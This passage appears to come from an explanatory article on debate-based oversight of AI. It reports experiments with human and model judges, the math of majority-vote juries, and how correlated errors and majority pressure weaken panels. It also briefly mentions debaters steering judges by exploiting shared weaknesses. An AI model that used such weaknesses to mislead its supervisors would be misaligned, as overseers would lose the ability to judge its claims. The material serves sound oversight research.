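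Language models gained much less consistently. When the researchers gave the five proprietary models no prior belief, only GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 lost some accuracy after debate and slightly more after consultancy, where the loss was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that many of the models already knew the relevant facts, so they had little to learn from a debate. The proprietary judges were also close to the debaters in ability, which makes them poor stand-ins for a much weaker supervisor.

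The researchers also instructed models to take on a true or a false general belief. Debate raised Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had a true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had a false one, so in both cases the model became more likely to follow the belief it already had. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

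### Seven judges

If one judge makes mistakes, a developer could ask several and go with the majority. Suppose seven judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least four of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(7, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(7−k), for k = 4 to 7, ≈ 0.967.

If seven judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote raises accuracy to about 97%. If all seven make the same mistakes, however, the majority is wrong whenever any one judge is, and accuracy stays at 80%.

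Voting can also make errors more likely. If a debater finds a question on which each independent judge is only 40% likely to be right, the majority of seven will be right 29% of the time.

Independent judges would be a strong defence against steering, but a small overlap in their errors can undo most of the protection. If seven judges each get 1% of final questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about roughly one question in three million. The chance that the jury would get at least one of 1,000 reachable questions wrong is then about 0.03%, compared with nearly 100% for a single judge. If the judges also share a misconception that affects one question in 1,000, that chance rises to about 63%, even though the jury is still right about 99.9% of questions on average.

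*SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, includes a formula for this effect. If K judges each have an error rate ε, and the average correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, seven judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.75 independent judges would. Adding more judges could never raise that number above two.

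Model judges seem to share many errors. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 83 cases that a judging model called Jev got wrong with high confidence. The median verdict of three large language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. In some of these cases, the answer key may be wrong and the judges right. But across seven sets of questions, no jury that used the median verdict was reliably better than the best single judge.

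### Did panels help?

Panels produced the highest human scores in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, who grouped answers they had already collected and calculated what a vote would have decided. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are statistically significant.

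Most of that improvement came from reading the debate, since individuals were already right 61.3% of the time afterwards. Counting votes raised this by about one percentage point, and weighting votes by confidence raised it by about four. A simple majority of three such judges would be right about 67% of the time if their errors were independent. The simple vote did worse, as one would expect if people who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. This comparison is rough because the samples were small and the groups varied in size.

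Discussing the debate with one another for three to ten minutes didn't make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before and 62.2% after. When two language models joined the discussion, each arguing for one of the statements, people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

Panels of language models showed no significant gain from voting. After a debate, the vote was right 53.8% of the time with three copies of Sonnet 4 and 56.3% with seven. The researchers had given each copy a true or a false belief, and in half the panels the false belief had a majority of one. If every copy had voted for its assigned belief, panels of any size would have been right half the time. The experiment tested whether a debate could correct an error that most of the panel shared, and it usually couldn't. The result is therefore only weak evidence against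 using juries whose members make independent errors.

The discussions among the models show how a majority can spread its errors. In panels of three copies of a model, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong switched to the right one, even though the judges who were right were more confident on average.

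Panels that combined different models did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while among seven copies of the same model it slightly reduced accuracy. Minority judges in the mixed panels were also more likely to adopt a right answer than to abandon one. The judges in these panels had different personas as well as different models, so either could explain the result. The researchers also didn't test a vote among mixed judges without discussion, which would be the most direct test of the proposal to use varied juries.

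Until someone runs that test, a designer can measure how often a jury's judges make the same errors. Seven independent judges who are each right 80% of the time should produce a wrong majority on about 3% of questions with known answers. If the majority is wrong on 15%, the judges share most of their errors, and adding more judges of the same kind will help little. The test questions should come from debates between trained debaters, because judges whose errors seem unrelated on ordinary questions may still share the weaknesses that debaters learn to look for.
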